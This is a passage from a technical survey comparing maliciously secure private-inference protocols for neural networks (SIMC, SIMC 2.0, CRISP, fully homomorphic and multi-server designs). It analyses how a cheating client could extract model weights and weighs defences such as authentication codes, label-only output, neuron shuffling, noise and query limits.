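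The powers of $\alpha$ separate different kinds of error. In Fang and colleagues' protocol, which follows the same plan, the sum is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most 3. A non-zero polynomial of that degree has at most three roots modulo a prime $p$, so the client passes with probability at most $3/p$. The random multipliers might also make the errors cancel, which adds about $1/p$. For a 44-bit prime, the total is at most $2^{-41}$, in line with the 40 bits of statistical security that Xu and colleagues aim for.

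At that level, repeated attempts don't help the client much. If it tried to shift a value in each of SEEK's 536 million queries for ResNet-18, it would have at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting even one past the check. The server would detect all the other attempts and could close the account after the first.

Chandran and colleagues report that SIMC uses 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and runs up to 11.4 times faster. For activation functions alone, it uses over 28 times less communication and is up to 43 times faster. Xu and colleagues put the reduction in communication for activations such as ReLU and ReLU6 at 28 to 33 times. Chandran and colleagues also report that SIMC outperforms the best semi-honest system of the time, so protecting against malicious clients need not make inference slower than it already was in existing systems.

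*Artifact Appendix* tells users to get these totals by running each type of layer separately and adding up the times and traffic, rather than from complete runs. This should give fair estimates for layers that run one after another, but it doesn't test the whole protocol with its final check. The *SIMC* code is also a proof-of-concept prototype, according to its repository.

SIMC does most of its work after the client has an input. A variant called SIMC++ moves most of that work into preprocessing, as Muse does. Its online phase is as efficient as Muse's, so its gains over Muse are in preprocessing.

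### SIMC 2.0 and the sign test

SIMC's circuit computes the whole of ReLU. Xu and colleagues observe that only one part of the function needs a circuit:

$$\text{ReLU}(u) = u \cdot \text{sign}(u),$$

where $\text{sign}(u)$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Their protocol, SIMC 2.0, garbles a circuit that outputs the bits of $u$ and its sign. The labels again serve as pads, this time to give the parties authenticated shares of $u$ and of the sign. The parties then multiply the two with a Beaver triple, in which every number has a tag.

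As in Delphi's quadratic layers, the client can alter the values it opens during this multiplication. The parties open $u - A$ and $\text{sign}(u) - B$ for random $A$ and $B$. If the client adds $e$ to the first value, the parties compute $(u + e) \cdot \text{sign}(u)$ and a valid tag for that wrong product, because the error enters the value and the tag in the same way. A later check of the product would miss the error, so the parties must check the opened values against the tags for those values.

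The triple also has to be correct, and *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) warns that a valid MAC doesn't guarantee this. In SIMC 2.0, the client encrypts its shares of $A$ and $B$ and proves that the ciphertexts are valid. The server computes the product itself under encryption, so the client can't supply a wrong one.

Garbling only the sign test reduces the number of AND gates per ReLU from 249 to 161. AND gates account for most of a garbled circuit's size. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that the circuit shrinks by about two thirds, but the number of AND gates falls by about a third.

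Most of the speed-up comes from the linear layers. One ciphertext holds thousands of numbers in separate slots, and the server can multiply all of them at once. To add numbers in different slots, the server first has to line them up by rotating the ciphertext, which is slow. Because the result of a linear layer gets split into shares anyway, in SIMC 2.0 the server leaves the partial sums in their slots, masks each with a random number and sends them to the client. Each party then does the remaining additions on its own unencrypted share.

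For a layer with 4,096 inputs and one output, this reduces the rotations from 12 to none and the time from 14.4 to 1.6 milliseconds on a local network. A related method for convolutions gave a speed-up of up to 17.4 times. On complete networks for CIFAR-10 images, the gains are smaller:

| Network | SIMC, local network | SIMC 2.0, local network | Speed-up, local | Speed-up, remote server | Communication |
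|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.0 s | 35.2 s | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.42 to 0.29 GB |
| ResNet-18 | 77.1 s | 35.0 s | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.27 to 3.04 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 434.8 s | 111.3 s | 3.9 | 2.3 | 29.50 to 21.00 GB |
| ResNet-101 | 802.3 s | 186.5 s | 4.3 | 2.5 | 46.13 to 31.85 GB |

Xu and colleagues summarise their method as 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC, a range that applies to large networks on a local connection. A small fully connected network ran only 1.3 times faster. With a remote server, the large networks ran 1.8 to 2.6 times faster, over a connection that was still fast at 963 megabits per second. On an ordinary home connection, sending the data would take most of the time, so the speed-up would probably be closer to 1.4 times, which is roughly the factor by which the method reduces communication.

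### Communication per ReLU

The published formulas allow a more direct comparison of the activation layers. They depend on the length of a label in bits ($\lambda$), the length of a hidden value ($\kappa$), and the number of AND gates in the circuit ($g$). The last column uses $\lambda = 128$ and $\kappa = 44$.

| Protocol | Bits per ReLU | AND gates | Bytes per ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | at least $2g\lambda + 190\kappa\lambda + 232\kappa^2$ | left out here | over 189,900 |
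| SIMC | $2g\lambda + 4\kappa\lambda + 6\kappa^2$ | 249 | about 12,240 |
| SIMC 2.0 | $2g\lambda + 4\kappa\lambda + 6\kappa^2 + 2\kappa$ | 161 | about 9,430 |

The term $2g\lambda$ covers the garbled circuit, which has two ciphertexts per AND gate. In SIMC, $4\kappa\lambda$ appears to cover the input labels and the oblivious transfers. The pads account for $6\kappa^2$, since the server sends two encryptions of three numbers for each of the $\kappa$ bits, and each number is $\kappa$ bits long. SIMC 2.0 adds $2\kappa$ for the two numbers the parties exchange when they multiply by the sign.

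Counting Muse's circuit would hardly change the comparison, because it would add about 8,000 bytes if it had 249 gates, as in SIMC. Nearly all of Muse's bytes come from the terms with 190 and 232, which cover checking the client's numbers and making their tags.

With those 249 gates, the formulas put Muse's communication at about 16 times SIMC's, compared with the reported 28 to 33 times. The figures are consistent because the Muse formula is only a lower bound, but about half of the reported gap must come from communication that the formula leaves out. For SIMC 2.0, the formula gives the 9.21 kilobytes that Xu and colleagues report, if a kilobyte is 1,024 bytes. This is 23% less than SIMC's communication.

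SIMC's 12,240 bytes per ReLU also aren't far above the roughly 7,100 reported for Gazelle, which doesn't protect against malicious clients and uses much shorter numbers. Once the labels also serve as pads, the garbled circuit accounts for most of the communication, so further large reductions have to come from replacing it.

### CRISP

CRISP, which Fang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, replaces the circuit with function secret sharing. This technique splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals the function by itself. Each party evaluates its own key on the same public input, and the two results are additive shares of the function's value.

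For ReLU, the parties open $x + r$, the hidden value plus a random mask that neither of them knows. Their keys then give them shares of two coefficients, $(1, -r)$ if $x$ is positive and $(0, 0)$ otherwise. The first coefficient times $x + r$, plus the second, is

$$1 \cdot (x + r) - r = x \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0 \cdot (x + r) + 0 = 0.$$

A second pair of keys gives the coefficients $(\alpha, -\alpha r)$ instead, which turns the same opened number into the tag. Each party sends one masked number per ReLU, and the tags need no further messages. With 32-bit numbers, this takes 8 bytes online, compared with about 12,240 for SIMC.

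In the linear layers, SIMC multiplies the weights once by the values and once by the tags. CRISP does both in one multiplication. It uses CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on complex numbers, with the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part. For a real weight matrix $W$,

$$W(x + \alpha x\, j) = Wx + \alpha Wx\, j, \quad\text{where } j^2 = -1.$$

For example, if the small network's hidden values are $(2, 0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 5$, the input to the second layer is $(2 + 10j,\ 0,\ 1 + 5j)$ and the output is $(1 + 5j,\ 8 + 40j)$. The real parts are the logits and the imaginary parts are their tags.

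### What CRISP saves

Fang and colleagues claim to cut communication by up to 94% and latency by up to 43% compared with SIMC. The two figures come from different networks, and both cover only the online phase.

| Online phase | SIMC | CRISP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, communication | 174 MB | 49 MB | 72% |
| Two-layer network, time | 8.26 s | 4.66 s | 43% |
| Seven-layer network, communication | 2,244 MB | 136 MB | 94% |
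| Seven-layer network, time | 34.51 s | 22.44 s | 35% |

Almost all of the communication saving comes from the activations. In the seven-layer network from MiniONN, which Muse also uses, their communication falls from SIMC's 2,109 megabytes to 1.36 megabytes. At 8 bytes per ReLU, 1.36 megabytes covers about 170,000 ReLUs, so SIMC uses around 12,400 bytes per ReLU, close to what its formula gives. By Muse's formula, the same activations would take over 32 gigabytes.

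The time saving comes mostly from the linear layers, because the tests ran over a local network, where sending data takes little time. At 100 megabits per second, SIMC's 2,244 megabytes would take three minutes to send and CRISP's 136 megabytes would take about 11 seconds, so CRISP's advantage would be much larger than 35%. CRISP's advantage over SIMC 2.0 might be smaller, since SIMC 2.0 speeds up the linear layers by a different method. Fang and colleagues compare running times only with the original SIMC.

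CRISP barely affects accuracy. It classified 81.56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 81.61% for the unencrypted network.

The comparison leaves out part of the work of making the keys. Neither the server nor the client can make them alone, because whichever did would know $r$ and could subtract it from $x + r$ to read the hidden value. Fang and colleagues suggest using a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or a two-party protocol with malicious security. They report 78 megabytes of offline communication for the seven-layer network, or roughly 460 bytes per ReLU. This figure appears to cover only the delivery of finished keys, and a secure two-party protocol for making them would probably need far more communication. A dealer can make the keys with little work, but the model's secrecy then depends on a party that Muse and SIMC don't need, because a dealer that shared $r$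 with the client would give it the hidden values.

Shark, another inference system based on function secret sharing, also relies on a dealer, according to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*. Its dealer issues authenticated keys, which are larger than semi-honest ones.

CRISP's tags are weaker than SIMC's unless the parties use longer numbers. SIMC works modulo a prime, where only one $\alpha$ fits each guess of how the tag will change, while Fang and colleagues ran their experiments modulo $2^{32}$, where many values of $\alpha$ can fit the same guess. If the client shifts a value by $2^{31}$, the tag changes by 0 when $\alpha$ is even and by $2^{31}$ when it is odd, so the client guesses the change correctly half the time.

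A shift of $2^{30}$ is more useful because it makes every hidden value between $-2^{30}$ and $2^{30}$ positive without wrapping around, and so bypasses ReLU. The required change to the tag depends only on the remainder when $\alpha$ is divided by 4, so the client only has to guess that remainder. The same guess works when the client removes the shift, and for every other ReLU in the network, so a client could bypass all the ReLUs in a query with a one-in-four chance of passing the check.

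Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their check is weaker modulo a power of two. They cite a technique by Cramer and colleagues that adds $s$ bits to every number and reduces the chance of successful cheating to $2^{-s}$. With 32-bit values and $s = 40$, the numbers would be 72 bits long. A ReLU would then take 18 bytes online instead of 8, which is still very little, but the encryption in the linear layers would need larger parameters and more time. The reported measurements use 32-bit numbers, so they don't include this overhead.

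CKKS raises another problem, because its results are approximate and the final check requires exactly zero. A small rounding error in a tag would make the server reject an honest client, so the parties need enough precision to recover every tag exactly. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they ensure this. They also drop one of the two checks in the earlier method behind their activation protocol. That check prevents a client from learning something about hidden values by seeing whether the server stops the run. They give a plausible argument, though not a proof, that the attack would only reveal whether all of a layer's parameters are zero, which is unlikely, and that the final check catches wrong inputs anyway.

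### Does SIMC leak hidden values?

Fang and colleagues also argue that SIMC can reveal a layer's inputs and outputs to the client through the point-and-permute bit on each label. In SIMC, the client uses this bit to determine which of the two encrypted numbers its label opens. But the server assigns the bits at random for each circuit, so a client that sees a 1 doesn't learn whether the output bit is 0 or 1.

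Reusable garbled circuits would change this, because they let a client evaluate one circuit on several inputs with the same labels. If the server added point-and-permute bits to such a circuit, each bit would keep its meaning across queries, and the client could see when an output bit changed. The client could probably also work out which value of each point-and-permute bit means 0, since all of ReLU's output bits are 0 whenever the hidden value is negative. SIMC's circuit outputs the bits of both $y$ and $\text{ReLU}(y)$, so the client would learn both values over many queries.

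The client would then know the inputs and outputs of every linear layer after the first, and it could find the weights by regression. Fang and colleagues tested regression on only one layer, where the mean squared error was below 0.0001. MACs can't prevent this attack because the client doesn't change any shares.

However, SIMC as specified garbles a new circuit for each ReLU in each query. Reusing an ordinary garbled circuit would be unsafe in Delphi too. The leak would arise only if a developer replaced SIMC's circuits with reusable ones and then attached bits that the reusable scheme's security proof doesn't cover. Fang and colleagues accept most of this, describing the problem as an incompatibility that arises when developers add specific optimisations and noting that SIMC's proof covers only the basic protocol.

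Their experiment doesn't test the leak either. The regression starts from known inputs and outputs, so it shows what a client could do with them, but not that a client of a modified SIMC could get them. Some other optimisations they discuss remove the point-and-permute bits. A client then wouldn't know which number to decrypt, so the protocol would fail without leaking anything.

The argument is a useful warning to developers, but it is a weak reason to prefer CRISP, because a server can avoid the problem by implementing SIMC as described.

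Free-XOR, a more common optimisation, also needs care because it makes the two labels of every wire in a circuit differ by the same secret string $R$. Xu and colleagues use it in SIMC 2.0 and describe taking the pads directly from the labels. If a client XORed its label with the ciphertext it isn't meant to open, it would get the other number XOR $R$, and it knows that the two numbers differ by $\alpha$. Since $R$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every output bit, the client could probably solve for both after comparing enough bits, and with $\alpha$ it could forge any tag. The server can prevent this by hashing each output label together with its position and using the hash as the pad. The security argument for SIMC 2.0 requires the label a client lacks to look random, and hashing would restore that property.

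## Other changes that remove or weaken the attack

Authentication codes let the server detect when a client alters its shares. The server can instead use a protocol in which the client never holds a share of a hidden value, so it has nothing to shift. Other measures keep the Delphi-style protocol and add less overhead. The server can return only labels, shuffle neurons, add noise or limit queries. The client can still shift hidden values, but it may need many more queries to learn anything from them.

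### Running the whole network under encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its input, the server computes every layer on ciphertexts, and the client decrypts only the result. In the small network, the client would send an encryption of $(1, 0)$ and get back an encryption of $(1, 8)$. The hidden values stay encrypted on the server, so the client never holds the 73 that it replaces with 72 in the attack.

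This assumes that the client's ciphertexts and keys are well formed. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov, 2025) describes how the client also sends evaluation keys, which the server uses during the computation, for example to rotate a ciphertext. Malformed keys and ciphertexts therefore remain a risk, and the server needs the same protection against them as in a hybrid protocol.

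This is slow mainly because of the network's depth. The usual schemes can only add and multiply, so the server has to replace ReLU with a polynomial. Each multiplication adds noise to the ciphertext, and Chen and Fan write that schemes with a fixed number of multiplications can't handle networks of more than three or four layers. Deeper networks need bootstrapping, a slow step that clears the noise by running decryption under encryption. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) reports 37 bootstraps per prediction for ResNet-20, 61 for ResNet-32 and 128 for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

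Encrypted inference can run much faster on an AI accelerator. In *NPUFHE* (2026), one CIFAR-10 image took 810.70 seconds to pass through an encrypted ResNet-20 on an ordinary processor and 9.87 seconds on an Ascend NPU. Accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 92.41% without encryption. Batching also reduces the time per image. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports about 8.4 seconds per image for ResNet-20 in batches of 256, but this doesn't help a client with a single scan, because the whole batch takes over half an hour.

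*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that the best fully encrypted system takes tens of seconds to run ResNet-18 on ImageNet with one GPU. Jaguar, the fast hybrid protocol, takes 7.9 seconds. The two figures come from different hardware, but they suggest that removing the client's access now makes inference several times slower, not thousands of times slower as it once did.

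The same paper's system avoids bootstrapping by having the client compute the activations between layers. The paper calls this design non-interactive because the parties run no joint protocol for the activations, but the client still handles hidden values and can change them. A server operator choosing a protocol to resist this attack should therefore check who computes the activations, even if the protocol is described as non-interactive.

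### One garbled circuit for the whole network

The server can also garble the entire network as one circuit. The client gets the labels for its input by oblivious transfer and evaluates the circuit. The oblivious transfer has to be secure against a malicious receiver, as in SIMC. The client can't read the labels that encode hidden values or produce labels for different values, so it can choose only its input.

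Delphi garbles only the activations because linear layers are inefficient to garble. *FOBNN* (2024) points out that garbled circuits have a high overhead for addition and multiplication, which make up most of a network's computation. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers the simple way takes 64 AND gates just for the products of individual bits. At 32 bytes per gate, that is about 2 kilobytes per multiplication. ResNet-20 does roughly 41 million multiplications per image, so the server would have to garble a new circuit and send at least 84 gigabytes for each query.

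Garbling is much faster than homomorphic encryption on a tiny network. Cheerla and colleagues tested both methods on a two-layer network with three inputs. Compared with ordinary computation, the garbled circuit was about 161 times slower and homomorphic encryption was more than 20,000 times slower. The test puts homomorphic encryption at a disadvantage, because each ciphertext had room for 8,192 numbers and held only three. The garbled version also exchanged 3.76 mebibytes, which is a lot for a network of that size.

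Arithmetic garbling works with whole numbers instead of bits, which makes it more efficient. Ball, Carmer and colleagues (2019), in *Garbled Neural Networks are Practical*, reported gains of up to 100 times over ordinary garbling. Sander, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Dash*, ran the technique on a GPU and got online times between 10 milliseconds and 1.4 seconds on six small networks, with one round of communication.

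These times don't apply to a server that wants to hide its weights. In Dash, the label for a number $a$ is $\ell_0 + aR$, where $\ell_0$ and $R$ are random. To multiply $a$ by a weight $c$, the evaluator multiplies the label:

$$c(\ell_0 + aR) = c\,\ell_0 + (ca)R.$$

Multiplying by $c$ this way is efficient because it needs no ciphertexts, but the evaluator has to know $c$. Sander and colleagues designed Dash to protect inputs and outputs, and state that the standard scheme doesn't keep the model private. To hide the weights, the server would have to enter them as secret inputs, and the multiplications would then need ciphertexts. Restricting the weights to 1 and −1 makes the multiplications efficient again, but Mann and colleagues warn that this may reduce accuracy.

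### Moving the computation to several servers

In another group of protocols, the client splits its input among several servers, as the model owner does with the weights. The servers compute the layers without the client, which only combines the shares of the result they return.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes such a protocol for three servers. Each value is the sum of three shares, and each server holds two of them. For example, the hidden value −3, or 1006 modulo 1009, might have the shares 157, 400 and 449. The first server holds 157 and 400, the second 400 and 449, and the third 449 and 157. No server can work out the value alone. If the first server changes its 400 to 404, its copy no longer matches the second server's. Mosformer combines this redundancy with authentication codes, and the servers stop the run if a check fails.

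The protocol tolerates one malicious server out of three. Any two servers hold all three shares, so two that collude can read the weights and the client's input by combining them. The model owner could run one server itself, but it would still depend on the other two not colluding. Mann and colleagues give competing cloud providers as an example of parties that might not collude. Relying on that may be reasonable for a large company, but it is harder to justify for a small provider that has to rent all three servers.

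Semi-honest versions offer less protection. They stop an ordinary client from reaching the hidden values, but a client that controls one server could shift the values on that server, much as the cheating servers do in the attacks on private training.

Mosformer ran ResNet-50 on a full-size image in 11.44 seconds online, with 4.40 gigabytes of communication and 1,235 rounds. If the servers were far enough apart that each round took 50 milliseconds, the rounds alone would take about a minute. Mosformer also runs language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Cheng and colleagues describe two-party transformer inference with full malicious security as an open problem, so using several servers may currently be more realistic for these models.

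### Returning labels instead of logits

If the client receives only the label, it can no longer build equations from the logits, but it can still see whether a tie has broken. SEEK uses 45.8 queries per weight with labels alone, compared with $1/n_c$ when logits are available, so hiding the logits multiplies the number of queries by about $45.8\,n_c$, or 458 for ten classes and 45,800 for a thousand. The change is simple, but honest clients lose the scores, which they may want in order to judge how certain a prediction is.

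This protection is weaker for smaller networks. Attacking a ten-class model with 10,000 weights would take 458,000 queries, which a patient client could make if the protocol is fast.

### Shuffling the neurons

The server can also put a layer's neurons in a secret order before the activation step and restore the order afterwards. This doesn't help if the server always uses the same order, because the client then recovers the network with its neurons rearranged, which gives the same predictions.

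A new order for every query is more of an obstacle, because the client no longer knows which neuron it is shifting. But it can bypass or zero a whole layer by treating all positions alike, and it can often recognise a single neuron from the result. Suppose the client knows the three columns of $W_2$ in the small network, sends the input $(1, 0)$ and lets one unknown neuron through:

| Logits | Matching column of $W_2$ | Neuron | Hidden value |
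|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | (1, 3) | First | 2 |
| (−6, 3) | (2, −1) | Second | −3 |
| (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | Third | 1 |

With shuffling, the logits are always a multiple of one column, so the client can identify both the neuron and its value. The client learns the columns by overwriting one position with 1 and repeating the query until it has seen every column. Shuffling raises the average number of queries for this step from 3 to 5.5 for three columns, and by a factor of about 6.8 for 512 columns. Shuffling also limits the client to reading one hidden value per query instead of $n_c$.

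Chen and Fan write that shuffling makes their attack harder only by a constant factor, but they give no derivation or experiment. The claim is less obvious for a client that sees only labels, because its bisection has to return to the same neuron repeatedly, and a fresh order each time prevents that. The evidence against shuffling is stronger for a client that decrypts whole layers, as in the attack on SAFHIRE.

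### Adding noise to the output

*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) proposes adding random noise to the logits and tests this against clients that try to manipulate a prediction. Such a client changes an image slightly and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls. The noise makes the client keep some changes that did not lower the true score.

On CIFAR-10, the attack pushed an image into a chosen wrong class 94.2% of the time when the network was undefended. Adding noise, and training the network to handle it, reduced this to 8.1%. Clients that would accept any wrong class still succeeded 36.6% of the time.

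The networks in these tests ran entirely under homomorphic encryption, so the client had no shares to alter. Xue and colleagues also didn't try to recover weights. Their results show that noise can keep a client with a few hundred queries per image from detecting small differences between scores. A client that can shift hidden values can make those differences larger, so the results don't show that noise would hide the weights from it.

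Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in Xue and colleagues' setting, and the weights have eight fractional bits. Rounding recovers a weight exactly only if the error is below $1/512$. If the client overwrites one input of the last layer with 1, the noise is far larger than that. If it uses 200 instead and divides the result by 200, the noise shrinks to 0.0005, small enough to recover nearly every weight exactly. If the modulus is too small for such large values, the client can average repeated queries, but it would need about 40,000 of them for the same precision.

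Xue and colleagues tested averaging over up to five repeats of each query. The failure rate when aiming for a chosen wrong class fell from 91.9% to 83.5% with three repeats, then rose to 92.0% with five. The total number of queries was fixed, so more repeats left the client with fewer changes to try. A client recovering weights has no such limit unless the server sets one.

One suggested remedy is to add noise with an average of 3 instead of 0, with a reported failure rate of 90.7%. It's hard to see why this would work, since a constant offset cancels when the client subtracts one query from another.

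Noise might hinder the attack more if the server returned only labels. A client looking for a broken tie has to detect a very small gap between two logits. Noise of 0.1 on each logit changes the gap by about 0.14, so detecting a gap of 0.001 would take on the order of 20,000 repeats. The client could reduce the number of repeats by shifting many copies of a hidden value together, as SEEK does in convolutions. Nobody appears to have tested noise combined with label-only output.

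### Counting and limiting queries

The masks hide a query's content, so the server has to judge an account by how many queries it makes, how much preprocessing it requests and how often it breaks off a run.

Mann and colleagues mention query limits and less detailed outputs as possible remedies for model extraction in general. The two work much better together. If a service allowed 100 queries per account per day, extracting ResNet-18 from logits would take 117 account-days, meaning one account for 117 days or 117 accounts for one day. Extracting it from labels alone would take 5.4 million account-days.

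A service that checks its customers' identities can enforce such a limit. With free anonymous accounts, the limit mostly inconveniences honest users.

### What permitted queries still reveal

A client that cannot deviate from the protocol can still make its permitted queries and use the answers to extract or copy the model, or to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Mann and colleagues call this leakage an intrinsic property of a prediction service.

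Replacing ReLU with a simple polynomial can even make this easier. If the small network squared its hidden values, its logits for an input $(a, b)$ would be

$$21a^2 - 62ab + 8b^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 5a^2 + 32ab + 37b^2.$$

Three honest queries, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, reveal all six coefficients. The client could then predict every answer without knowing any of the twelve weights.

This shortcut quickly becomes useless as networks grow. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* includes a network with 784 inputs and two squaring layers. The network has about 118,000 weights, but each logit written as a polynomial could have about 16 billion coefficients.

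Sander and colleagues cite extraction attacks as their reason for leaving model privacy out of Dash, and call model privacy an impossible goal in many scenarios. This is fair for small models and for clients that only want a substitute model, but too pessimistic about the exact weights of a deep network. Published attacks with honest queries have recovered only networks much smaller than ResNet-18.
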